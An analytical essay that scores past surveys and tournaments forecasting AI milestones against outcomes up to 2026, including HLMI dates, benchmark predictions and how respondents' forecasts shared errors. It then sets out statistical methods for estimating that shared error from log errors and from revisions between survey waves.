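The count of early and late tasks depends partly on the date of the count, because an early success can be counted as soon as it happens, while a task can't be counted as late until its forecast date has passed. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median answer for a 50% chance was exactly ten years, or 2026. By early 2023, AI had met six of these, which all counted as early, but none of the other nine could yet count as late.

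It was also too early to check coverage for most of the tasks. By February 2023, only three of the 32 (poker, grouping unfamiliar objects into classes, and Angry Birds) had reached the date by which respondents were 90% sure of success. Alexander's single miss should therefore be counted out of three tasks rather than 32.

Nobody appears to have published a complete regrading since then, although the forecasts are now much easier to test because nine tasks have passed their 90% dates. Both graders had already counted four of these as met. The other five are Angry Birds, StarCraft, telephone banking, folding laundry, and beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of training. If the forecasts are well calibrated, only about one of the nine should still be unmet, so a new grading could start with these five.

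The forecasts implied that seven or eight of the group of 15 tasks would be feasible by mid-2026, and six already were by early 2023. If AI has since met more than two of the other nine, respondents were somewhat too pessimistic about this group. Those nine include the Top 40 song, the imitation of Taylor Swift, reading text aloud indistinguishably from a voice actor, and assembling any LEGO set. Deciding whether AI has met several of them requires careful judgement about their wording.

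At least two of the tasks that Levermore left open seem settled. One is writing the history essay, which he soon accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released just after his cut-off, could do. The other is matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. In July 2026, several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but that contest is for school students, so the scores don't directly meet the milestone. However, the definition requires only that a leading laboratory could reach the Putnam standard within a year, and I think a laboratory with such a system very probably could.

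Respondents had given the Putnam task a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2051, so AI did it at least five years before the start of the 80% range. Levermore's grading gave this forecast a penalty of 0.01, which becomes 0.81 under the same rounding rule now that the task has been done. The related task of proving publishable theorems is harder to judge, because the system must do it "routinely and autonomously" and also choose what to prove. Respondents had given that task a 10% chance by 2026.

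### Many milestones, one technology

A single advance can settle several of the 32 tasks at once, so they provide fewer than 32 independent tests of the forecasts. Alexander reports that his judges counted five new milestones as met by ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months before Levermore's grading date. The completed tasks on both lists include answering factual questions, answering questions that have no definite answer, and explaining moves in a game, all of which a good general language model can attempt.

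Suppose OpenAI and its competitors had released no such product until the summer of 2023, and AI had still not achieved three tasks that Levermore listed at 10% (open-ended factual questions, questions without definite answers, and explaining moves) by February. His score would have been 0.14 instead of 0.21, a much better result for the same forecasts, because a product came out half a year later.

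Respondents who underestimated language models were likely to be wrong about all of these tasks at once. We don't know how many separate technical advances the list tests, but the number is clearly well below 32. Any estimate of shared error based on these scores has to allow for this overlap between tasks.

### Dates that moved back

AI Impacts asked about the tasks again in 2022 and 2023, with minor edits to some descriptions. Grace and colleagues report that, of 18 tasks from 2016, respondents in those surveys gave later dates for 15 and earlier dates for three. They don't explain why they compare only 18 of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey, but they probably used the 18 shown in the 2016 paper's main chart.

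Alexander's figures for 2016 and 2022 cover all 32 tasks and agree well with the chart. His table also has later forecast dates for 15 of the charted tasks. The three with earlier dates are the Putnam, publishable theorems and the bestselling novel. Across the full list, 27 dates moved later, and the median shift was three years in the six years between the surveys.

Moving a forecast date back is not necessarily a mistake. If AI has the same chance of reaching a milestone every year, the expected wait is unchanged after six years without success, so the forecast date should move back by six years. People who had expected a robot to fold laundry by 2021 were right to give a later date once 2021 had passed. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016, so the later dates came mostly from different people.

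Alexander suspects that respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for the task's difficulty, whatever year they were asked. The answers give this some support, since the 15 tasks at exactly ten years in 2016 were followed by 16 of 32 medians at exactly five years in 2022. Such a habit can produce good forecasts by luck. If respondents always say that a moderately hard task is six years away, and it arrives in 2023, the 2016 forecast will be off by about one year and the 2022 forecast by about five.

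The habit can't be the whole explanation, because the Putnam forecast shortened from 35 years to five, a large and well-justified change. But the habit is a good reason not to treat the 2016 score as a measure of skill that carries over to other waves.

### Forecasts for tasks already done

The most awkward result of the 2022 wave concerns tasks that AI had arguably completed before the survey began. Grace and colleagues deliberately kept every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved it. Alexander's table includes four with a completion date before 2022:

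| Task | First met, according to Alexander | 50% year given in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2025 |
| Create a video of a scene from a new angle | 2021 | 2027 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2021 | 2025 |

The claim that respondents predicted the past is fair for poker but less certain for the other tasks. In 2019, a program called Pluribus beat professional Texas hold 'em players, including a World Series champion, and all three of Alexander's judges agreed that this was good enough. The 2016 respondents had given 2019 as their 50% year. But a respondent who read the Python task strictly could have thought that no system had yet done it under the stated conditions.

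Respondents may also have assumed that a survey about the future would not list finished tasks, and so imagined a harder version of each one. A few answered zero years, but others may have doubted their own reading of the question. Alexander checks this explanation against the five milestones that ChatGPT met a few months after the survey. Those tasks were still unfinished when respondents answered, yet the median answers were between four and ten years. Since respondents gave long dates for both groups of tasks, most of the error probably doesn't come from doubts about the questions.

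A simpler explanation is that most respondents did not know about Pluribus. AI Impacts assigns the tasks at random, so a specialist in medical imaging may be asked when AI will reach a poker milestone. If three respondents in ten had heard of Pluribus and answered zero, the median would still have come from the other seven. This is a strong argument for giving extra weight to people who work on the task, at least for narrow milestones.

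Katja Grace has since written in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that there is little reason to think the survey's forecasts are highly reliable, and that readers should treat them as rough estimates.

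## How forecasts made since 2022 have scored

The 2016 respondents judged the overall pace of AI progress about right and made errors in both directions, but forecasters since 2022 have mostly underestimated AI's capabilities. The newer exercises also tested superforecasters, enthusiasts and the general public, so we can check whether different groups made the same mistakes.

### Four surprises in the 2022 tournament

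The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. They discussed the questions in teams, and the organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four were about AI test results, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened:

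| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Someone who gives an event a 10% chance should see it happen one time in ten, so one low figure proves little. Four together are harder to excuse, but how much harder depends on how closely the results are linked. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probability for all four would be

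0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about one in 32,000. The experts' probability would be one in 500. But better language models raised all of these scores, so the results were far from independent. With the closest possible link between them, the probability of all four would equal the lowest figure in each column, 2.3% or 8.6%. The superforecasters look badly wrong on either calculation, but the four results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

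The participants expected far more progress in climate technology than occurred, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among domain experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and domain experts 0.60 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Their better result on AI could therefore come from optimism about their own subjects, so it is weak evidence that they understood AI better.

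Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual participants did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions favoured such rules because they concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, as expected when individual errors cancel. Even so, the medians did not beat trend extrapolation. Combining the two groups' forecasts could not have corrected the errors on AI, because both groups erred in the same direction.

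### One-year forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, asked 421 people to predict where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. It recruited most of them through the newsletter and social media. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, much sooner than the researchers who answer the ESPAI expect it. The table combines the median forecasts with outcomes and interval coverage from an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

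| Measure | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
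| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Five of the seven medians were too low and two were too high, though two of the low ones were almost exactly right. The largest underestimate was for revenue. Part of that error came from the survey's starting figure, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024 and was already out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, far below the outcome.

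Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because of faults in the test. Epoch AI thought this unlikely, since it estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. But OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a system that solved everything correctly might score only about 84%. Respondents could therefore have predicted coding ability correctly even though they overestimated the score.

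The overall FrontierMath median was almost exactly right, but forecasts went from too low to too high during the survey. While it was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported a score of about 25%, when the previous best was 2%. The announcement moved the median forecast from around 30% below the eventual result to around 10% above it. The 25% score was OpenAI's own measurement, and o3 scored no higher than 18.7% in Epoch AI's tests.

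Respondents could also give an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and between 35% and 39% of them gave a valid one, depending on the question. Of these 906 intervals, about 77% contained the outcome, which is close to what it should be. The individual questions were much less even. If respondents' errors were independent, chance would usually keep coverage within about seven points of 80% on each question, but on revenue it was 22 points too low. People who had chosen sensible widths on average were therefore wrong together when the whole group misjudged a question. (The OSWorld coverage may be slightly out of date, because Epoch AI raised that outcome from 66.3% after publication.)

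AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. However, OpenAI alone decided all three outcomes, and its decisions are not independent measurements of danger.

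### LEAP forecasts and their deadlines

The Forecasting Research Institute uses its expert panel, LEAP, to collect forecasts of AI time horizons, a measure from the research group METR. Here, a time horizon is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes successfully 80% of the time. The longest was 1.5 hours when the panel's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

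The question asks for the longest horizon that any model reaches in 2026, so the answer cannot fall below 3.1 hours. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours can therefore be at most 10% too high, but it could still be far too low. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) gives his own forecast of six hours, which he still considered on track in late October. That forecast implies a doubling about every four months from the same 1.5 hours.

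Todd, a writer who joined the panel in August 2025, explains that forecasters did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. He often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends, but the faster trend continued. Many panelists probably faced the same choice, so it is a plausible source of shared error.

The experts' longer-range forecast implies an even sharper slowdown. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Starting from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, the horizon would reach that length by doubling only about once every three years. The superforecasters' median date was 2028, so on this question they expected faster progress than the experts did, the reverse of the pattern in the 2022 tournament.

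Other LEAP forecasts were further off. Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI systems had reached 40% by the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, also well above the average in every group. The best system had reached 53% a year before the deadline.

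Forecasts of AI use were closer. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

### Code and mathematics in the ESPAI

The 2023 ESPAI respondents gave at least a 50% chance that two coding tasks would be feasible for AI by 2028. One is to build a working payment website from specifications. The other is to download an open language model and fine-tune it (train it further) until it scores better on a chosen benchmark. The system must do both without further human help.

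AI has very probably met the fine-tuning milestone already. RE-Bench includes a task of this kind, and by the end of 2025 an AI system had beaten the benchmark's human baseline on average, although Epoch AI notes that this result covers only five of the seven tasks. It is less certain that AI can build the payment site. The survey counts a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could get AI to do it within a year. Success on three-hour programming tasks suggests that a laboratory could, but does not show that the site would handle real payments securely. If AI can already do both tasks, the 2028 forecasts were at most a few years too late.

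In mathematics, the forecasts may be off by decades. Grace and colleagues report a forecast that AI has a 50% chance of proving publishable theorems by 2045, 22 years away, and of solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050, 27 years away. The 2024 respondents moved the open-problem date to about 2054, according to Todd.

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Formal validation could take several years. In October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that many include proofs written for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors.

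Even if a Lean proof is correct, mathematicians still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended claim and whether the result is important. A solution to any suitable long-standing problem would meet the milestone, so it does not depend on the Navier–Stokes claim. If mathematicians confirm even one such solution, the 2023 forecast was about 24 years too late. The theorem-proving milestone is more demanding in other ways, since the system has to choose its own theorems and succeed routinely.

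Respondents also expected machines to write a novel good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list before they could produce publishable theorems, an order that now looks doubtful. The 50% date for the novel was within ten years, at least 12 years before the date for the theorems.

The changes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys suggest a reason for the errors. Among respondents who answered in years, the average date for the novel moved about six years earlier, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 9.7 years. The average for publishable theorems did not change, though the interval extended about seven years either way. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys and wrote fluent prose but unreliable mathematics, so researchers who all relied on that experience would have moved the novel forecast earlier and left the theorem forecast unchanged. Later language models improved quickly at mathematics,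 probably in part because software can check many answers automatically, which makes it easy to train models on those problems.

Sampling error is at most about six percentage points for a single task, so it cannot explain a miss this large. Moving all of the survey's dates earlier by the same number of years would have made some of them less accurate, because its forecasts for code seem to have been only slightly too late.

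### Intervals that exclude each other

Late in 2024, the researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, each with a 90% interval. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) showed, before the outcomes were known, that many of the intervals were too narrow.

One question asked what share of the other entrants the best AI system would beat in a major programming contest. The readers' intervals were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer lay inside more than half of them. For example, if three people give the ranges 20–40%, 50–70% and 80–95%, at most one can be right. Anyone unsure could have answered 0–100%, but most gave a much narrower range.

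Carlini reports that the overconfidence was consistent across all his questions. Low coverage on just one question would not prove overconfidence, because people with well-chosen intervals can all miss the same surprise, as the AI Digest respondents showed. But if the highest possible coverage is below 90% on every question, the average must also be below 90%, whatever the outcomes.

His method worked only because readers disagreed. If every reader had answered 60–70%, it would have revealed no error, even if they were all wrong.

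The AI Digest respondents chose much better interval widths than Carlini's readers did, and their 80% intervals contained the actual result 77% of the time. They were forecasting only a year ahead, the survey gave them current values, and they could skip the interval if they didn't want to give one. Carlini's readers had to forecast two to five years ahead, which may be why they did worse.

### Forecasts that were too fast

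Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that a good rule of thumb would have been to expect anything these leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

That error is small in months, but at the upper end it is a factor of three. If the same factor applied to a promise of human-level AI in three years, it could take nine. AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, was more accurate. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at between 70% and 90% of its pace, so a development that it placed a year ahead would have taken between 13 and 17 months. Even this scenario underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company at $38 billion a year in September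 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

A collection of public predictions gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September 2026 and counted one as correct, the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses were all too fast:

- AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
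- AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

This sample is small and biased, since the site picks the predictions that attract the most attention, and those tend to be confident claims that something dramatic will happen soon. The results are a good reason not to take such claims literally, but they are a poor measure of how a typical expert performs. The weakness of Todd's sample is that it relies heavily on questions he answered himself, many of them about benchmarks on which AI improved quickly. Still, he reports his own errors openly, and the 2022 tournament supports his main conclusion with questions he did not choose.

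The two collections also cover different subjects. Most of the forecasts that were too slow concern test scores, while three of the four on the Ledger's list of misses concern AI doing people's jobs. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he considers them right. The main exception is revenue, which measures what customers will pay for and grew faster than even bullish forecasters expected, though customers can pay for AI that is still far from replacing the people who use it.

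### From resolved questions to long-range dates

Recent forecasts were mostly too slow, but this does not establish that HLMI will arrive earlier than the surveys predict, because some of the evidence is biased towards early successes. Many of the LEAP forecasts run to the end of 2026 or later, and until then a success can be scored but a failure cannot. The same bias was present when graders scored the 2016 milestones in 2023. It also affects the Olympiad question, which asked for the year in which AI would win gold and would have stayed open if AI had failed in 2025.

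The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because all its questions had the same deadline. Its medians still tended to be too low, but the errors were smaller and some were overestimates. However, its respondents expected unusually fast AI progress, so a more typical group would probably have underestimated by more.

Benchmarks are also an unrepresentative sample of work. Researchers prefer tasks that software can grade, and companies can train their systems on similar ones. Epoch AI notes that even RE-Bench, which imitates AI research, has clear feedback and few things happening at once, while real researchers work with millions of lines of code. The HLMI date depends on the work that takes longest to automate. Grace and colleagues report that respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to need 17 years before it could wire a new house, one of the longest forecasts for any task. Rapid progress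 in mathematics is weak evidence of when AI will be able to do that kind of work.

Accuracy on recent questions has not shown who understands the future of AI best, because the best short-range forecasters did not clearly favour one view of the long run in either exercise. In the tournament, short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-range risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the AI research benchmarks slightly better than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). As Epoch AI explains, someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect HLMI to take decades if they think the benchmarks leave out most of what makes work difficult.

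Anyone who uses these scores to correct the HLMI date also has to choose which past error to apply. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. It reached 94% in about a fifth of that time. If the 2023 HLMI forecast of 24 years were wrong by the same factor, the date would be around 2028. The 2016 radiologist forecast allowed five years, but it has not come true after more than twice that time. If the HLMI forecast were wrong by at least that factor, the date would be 2071 or later. Neither date is a sensible forecast, although both are calculated from the errors of resolved predictions about AI.

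The tournament participants forecast when advanced AI would arrive, defined as a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives a median of 2060 for superforecasters, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The nine AI specialists who answered had a median of 2046 and an interval from 2029 to 2100.

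During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI specialists' dates grew by 35%. If the kind of AI system they were forecasting appears before 2035, its arrival date will fall outside the superforecasters' interval, even though their forecasts had moved closer together.

Another tournament question will be resolved in 2030, based on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has said that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI specialists 9%, but only five specialists answered.

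## Estimating shared error in AI surveys

Researchers can detect an error that all respondents share by comparing their answers to many questions with the known outcomes, but they cannot detect it from the answers to one question whose outcome is still unknown. Repeated surveys provide weaker evidence of shared error, because if a group's forecast changes a lot, at least one of its forecasts must have been far from the truth.

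### Splitting the error on resolved questions

An analyst starts with each respondent's forecast for every task that has an outcome, because the calculation uses the spread of the individual answers as well as their median. Respondents who answered in years gave their 50% year directly. For everyone else, the analyst can read that year off the fitted curve.

A miss of three years is large for a task that respondents expected in five years and small for one they expected in forty. Ratios put such errors on one scale, and logarithms give a forecast that was twice too long the same weight as one that was half as long as it should have been:

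log error = ln(forecast years / actual years)

The forecast and the actual wait are both measured from the date of the survey. A log error of 0 means the forecast was exact, 0.69 means it was twice the actual wait, and −0.69 means it was half the actual wait.

The log scale has some weaknesses. Neither "zero years" nor "never" has a finite logarithm, so the analyst has to replace them with some limit and check how much the choice matters. Tasks that AI achieves soon after a survey can also produce very large errors. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors from late 2019. The aggregate forecast gave AI an even chance of beating professional game testers at all Atari games by 2024, about four and a half years away. Five to six months after the survey, DeepMind announced a system that Zhang's team judged to have met the milestone.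 The forecast wait was therefore about ten times too long, a log error of 2.3, and one such task could dominate an average of squared errors. Counting any wait under a year as a full year would reduce the log error to 1.5.

For a task that AI has not yet achieved, the time since the survey is a lower bound on the actual wait. If respondents expected AI to achieve a task in five years and it still hasn't after ten, the log error is at most ln(5/10), or −0.69. The methods medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends also work here. The model uses the probability of the actual wait for each achieved task, and the probability of a wait longer than the time so far for each of the others. Leaving out the unachieved tasks would bias the sample towards early successes.

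The analyst then fits a model that splits each log error into five parts:

log error = overall lean + wave + question + respondent + remainder

| Part | What it captures | Does it shrink with more respondents? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall lean | A tendency to date everything too late, or too early | No |
| Wave | A mood particular to one survey, such as widespread pessimism in 2022 | No |
| Question | A common misjudgement of one task | No |
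| Respondent | One person's general optimism or pessimism | Yes |
| Remainder | Whatever is particular to one person's answer to one question | Yes |

The shared error variance, τ², is the square of the lean plus the variances of the wave and question parts. The individual error variance, σ², is the sum of the other two variances, and ρ is τ² divided by τ² + σ². If respondents misjudge a task differently in different waves, the model also needs a term for each combination of wave and question. Without it, the software would assign that error to the remainder, which is counted as individual error, and the estimate of ρ would be too low.

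### An invented example

Suppose AI has achieved six tasks from one wave, and 250 people forecast each of them. The figures in this table are invented.

| Task | Average log error | Forecast divided by actual wait | Squared average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.82 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.25 |
| D | −0.1 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| E | 0.4 | 1.49 | 0.16 |
| F | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.01 |
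| Mean | 0.3 | | 0.147 |

Within each task, individual log errors have a standard deviation of 0.9, so σ² is 0.81. A little of the 0.147 comes from sampling, because an average of 250 answers still contains 0.81/250, or 0.003, of individual variance. Subtracting it leaves a τ² of about 0.14, and

ρ = 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.81) ≈ 0.15

However many people answer, they provide no more information than 1/ρ independent respondents would, which is about seven here. The 250 people in the example already provide as much information as 6.5 independent respondents.

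Most of the shared error here is bias. The forecasts were too long by 0.3 on average, which contributes 0.3², or 0.09, to the shared error. If the analyst could subtract that bias from future forecasts, ρ would fall to about 0.07 and the limit would rise to about 14 respondents. But the correction helps only if the bias persists, and the analyst can't establish that from six tasks in one wave.

Suppose the survey had included a seventh task, which respondents expected AI to achieve in five years but which it has still not achieved after ten. The task's log error would be −0.69 or lower, which would raise τ² to at least 0.19 and cut the limit to about five respondents. An analyst who left the task out until AI achieved it would underestimate the shared error until then.

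Some of this shared error is luck. Even if the gamma curve for the 2016 history-essay forecast is perfectly calibrated, it implies a typical log error of about 0.8, or a mean square of about 0.65, much more than the 0.14 in the example. The respondents' curves may therefore already be wide enough to cover the shared error in their 50% years. Adding τ² to the full spread of the curve would count much of that uncertainty twice.

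### What the public data allow

Adamczewski has published the source data for his reanalysis of the 2023 wave. With individual answers, an analyst can estimate σ for any question without waiting for the outcome.

The invented value of 0.9 is realistic. For HLMI, the middle 70% of answers given in years ran from 7 to 50, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.95 on the log scale. The equivalent range for FAOL, 20 to 200 years, implies about 1.1. For the 2019 survey, the quartiles that Zhang and colleagues published imply standard deviations from about 0.4 for assembling an IKEA chair to 1.4 for finding a serious software vulnerability, though each figure comes from 20 people or fewer.

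Estimating τ² is harder because it requires outcomes. Levermore and Alexander graded the 2016 tasks but used group medians. Adamczewski used individual answers but did not compare them with outcomes. Zhang and colleagues planned to score forecasts as more milestones resolved, but counted only two as achieved by January 2022. None of them estimated ρ, although together their work supplies most of what an analyst would need to do so.

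Their two resolved milestones show how much can depend on the method. To combine answers, Zhang and colleagues took the median of the respondents' fitted gamma parameters, whereas the original ESPAI method averages the probabilities. Applied to the same 2016 answers, the two methods give these results:

| Milestone | Actual wait (years) | Forecast, median parameters | Log error | Forecast, mean probabilities | Log error |
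|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat top poker players | 3.1 | 5.0 | 0.48 | 3.7 | 0.18 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 3.8 | 17.3 | 1.52 | 8.9 | 0.85 |

The first method gives a mean squared error more than three times as large as the second does. Averaging individual log errors avoids the choice between methods, because it needs no aggregate curve. The two tasks are also a poor sample for estimating τ², since they are on the list only because AI achieved them early.

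### Revisions between waves

The dates that respondents gave for HLMI in successive waves offer another way to estimate error, without waiting for HLMI itself. Let F₁ be an earlier forecast, F₂ a later one and T the date on which HLMI arrives. The error of the earlier forecast has two parts:

T − F₁ = (F₂ − F₁) + (T − F₂)

If the later forecast uses all the information available at the time, its remaining error cannot be correlated with the revision. Otherwise, forecasters could have used the revision to improve F₂. The variances then add:

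variance of earlier error = variance of revision + variance of later error

Since the last term cannot be negative, the variance of the revision is a lower bound on the variance of the earlier forecast's error. The rule strictly applies only to expected dates, but a few answers of "never" make those useless, so the 50% years have to be used instead.

| Forecast | Move 2016–2022 | Move 2022–2023 | Move 2023–2024 | Typical move | Square root of summed squares | Net move |
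|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | −1 year | −13 | −5 | 8 years | 14 years | −19 years |
| FAOL | +28 years | −48 | −18 | 34 years | 58 years | −38 years |

The typical move is calculated as a root mean square. All three revisions count toward the error of the 2016 HLMI forecast, so that error would have a standard deviation of at least about 14 years. The 2023 forecast's one revision so far, of five years, is already about twice its largest possible sampling margin. Later waves will add more revisions, which can only raise the lower bound.

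Sampling differences slightly inflate each revision. They account for only a few percent of the squared change in HLMI between 2022 and 2023, but they matter much more for FAOL.

#### Testing the assumption

If respondents used all available information, nobody could predict the direction of their next revision. All three HLMI revisions were towards earlier dates, but three unpredictable revisions would all go the same way one time in four. Another check compares the square of the net revision with the sum of the squared individual revisions, which should be equal on average. For HLMI, the squared net revision is 361 and the sum is 195. Respondents who reacted too slowly and kept revising in the same direction would produce this pattern. For FAOL, the figures are 1,444 and 3,412, because the second revision more than reversed the first. With three revisions in each series, chance could explain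 both results.

Other evidence counts more heavily against the assumption. Respondents seem to choose round numbers of years, which predictably pushes the forecast date back. They also put HLMI and FAOL 69 years apart, which they would not have done if they had combined everything they knew.

The effect on the bound depends on how the assumption fails. If respondents react too slowly, their revisions are too small, and the true error is probably larger than the bound suggests. If their forecasts contain random noise, the revisions can be too large. For example, suppose two forecasts each equal the true date plus an independent error with variance 100. Their difference has variance 200, so the supposed lower bound is twice the actual error variance.

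A weaker conclusion needs no assumption about how people use information. The 50% years from 2022 and 2023 differ by 13 years, so whenever HLMI arrives, at least one of them will be off by at least six and a half years. Likewise, at least one of the 50% years from 2016 and 2024 will be off by at least nine and a half years.

### The same people three years later

Successive ESPAI waves mostly sample different people, so a shift in forecasts could come from the new sample as well as from people changing their minds. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues recontacted all 352 respondents from 2016. They received 84 replies and could match 49 people's HLMI forecasts to their earlier ones, with the same definition and question format. The year by which the group gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076.

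The sample is too small to establish a shift of 14 years in little more than three. Randomisation tests gave p-values of 0.10 and 0.11. If these are treated as ordinary test results, they correspond to a 95% interval running from about three years earlier to about 31 years later.

The answers also changed differently in the two question formats:

| Answer | People | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
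| Median years until a 50% chance | 27 | 47 | 40 |
| Median probability within 40 years | 22 | 22% | 10% |
| Mean probability within 40 years | 22 | 42% | 25% |

Among those who answered in years, the median date moved from about 2063 to about 2059, which was not a significant change (p = 0.86). Those who answered in probabilities became much more sceptical (p = 0.03), but Zhang and colleagues ran three such tests, and correcting for that raises this p-value to about 0.08. The 14-year shift therefore came mainly from the 22 people who answered in probabilities, and it may reflect how they used a probability scale as much as their views on HLMI.

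The panel also provides direct evidence of noise in individual answers. Among the 27 people who answered in years, the mean time until a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 453 years to 125, and the mean for a 90% chance fell from about 11,300 to 625. The medians barely changed by comparison, so a few people had given extreme answers in 2016 and did not repeat them. An analyst could have predicted those revisions, so the assumption fails for individuals, but such noise matters much less in the average of a large sample.

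New information did not always bring the panel closer to the outcome. Seven people forecast the history essay in both the 2016 and 2019 surveys, and their 50% year moved from 2025 to 2034, farther from 2023, when Alexander judged that AI first wrote such an essay. A change in the question may explain part of the shift. The 2016 survey asked when the milestone would be feasible, while the 2019 survey asked when someone would achieve it and make it public.

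In the main 2019 sample, which consisted of newly invited researchers, the direction of some revisions depended on the aggregation method. Zhang and colleagues report earlier dates than in 2016 for 13 of 18 milestones, but for only seven in their supplementary results, which use the original ESPAI method. Anyone estimating error from revisions should therefore apply one method to every wave, then repeat the calculation with another.

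### Bias, information and noise

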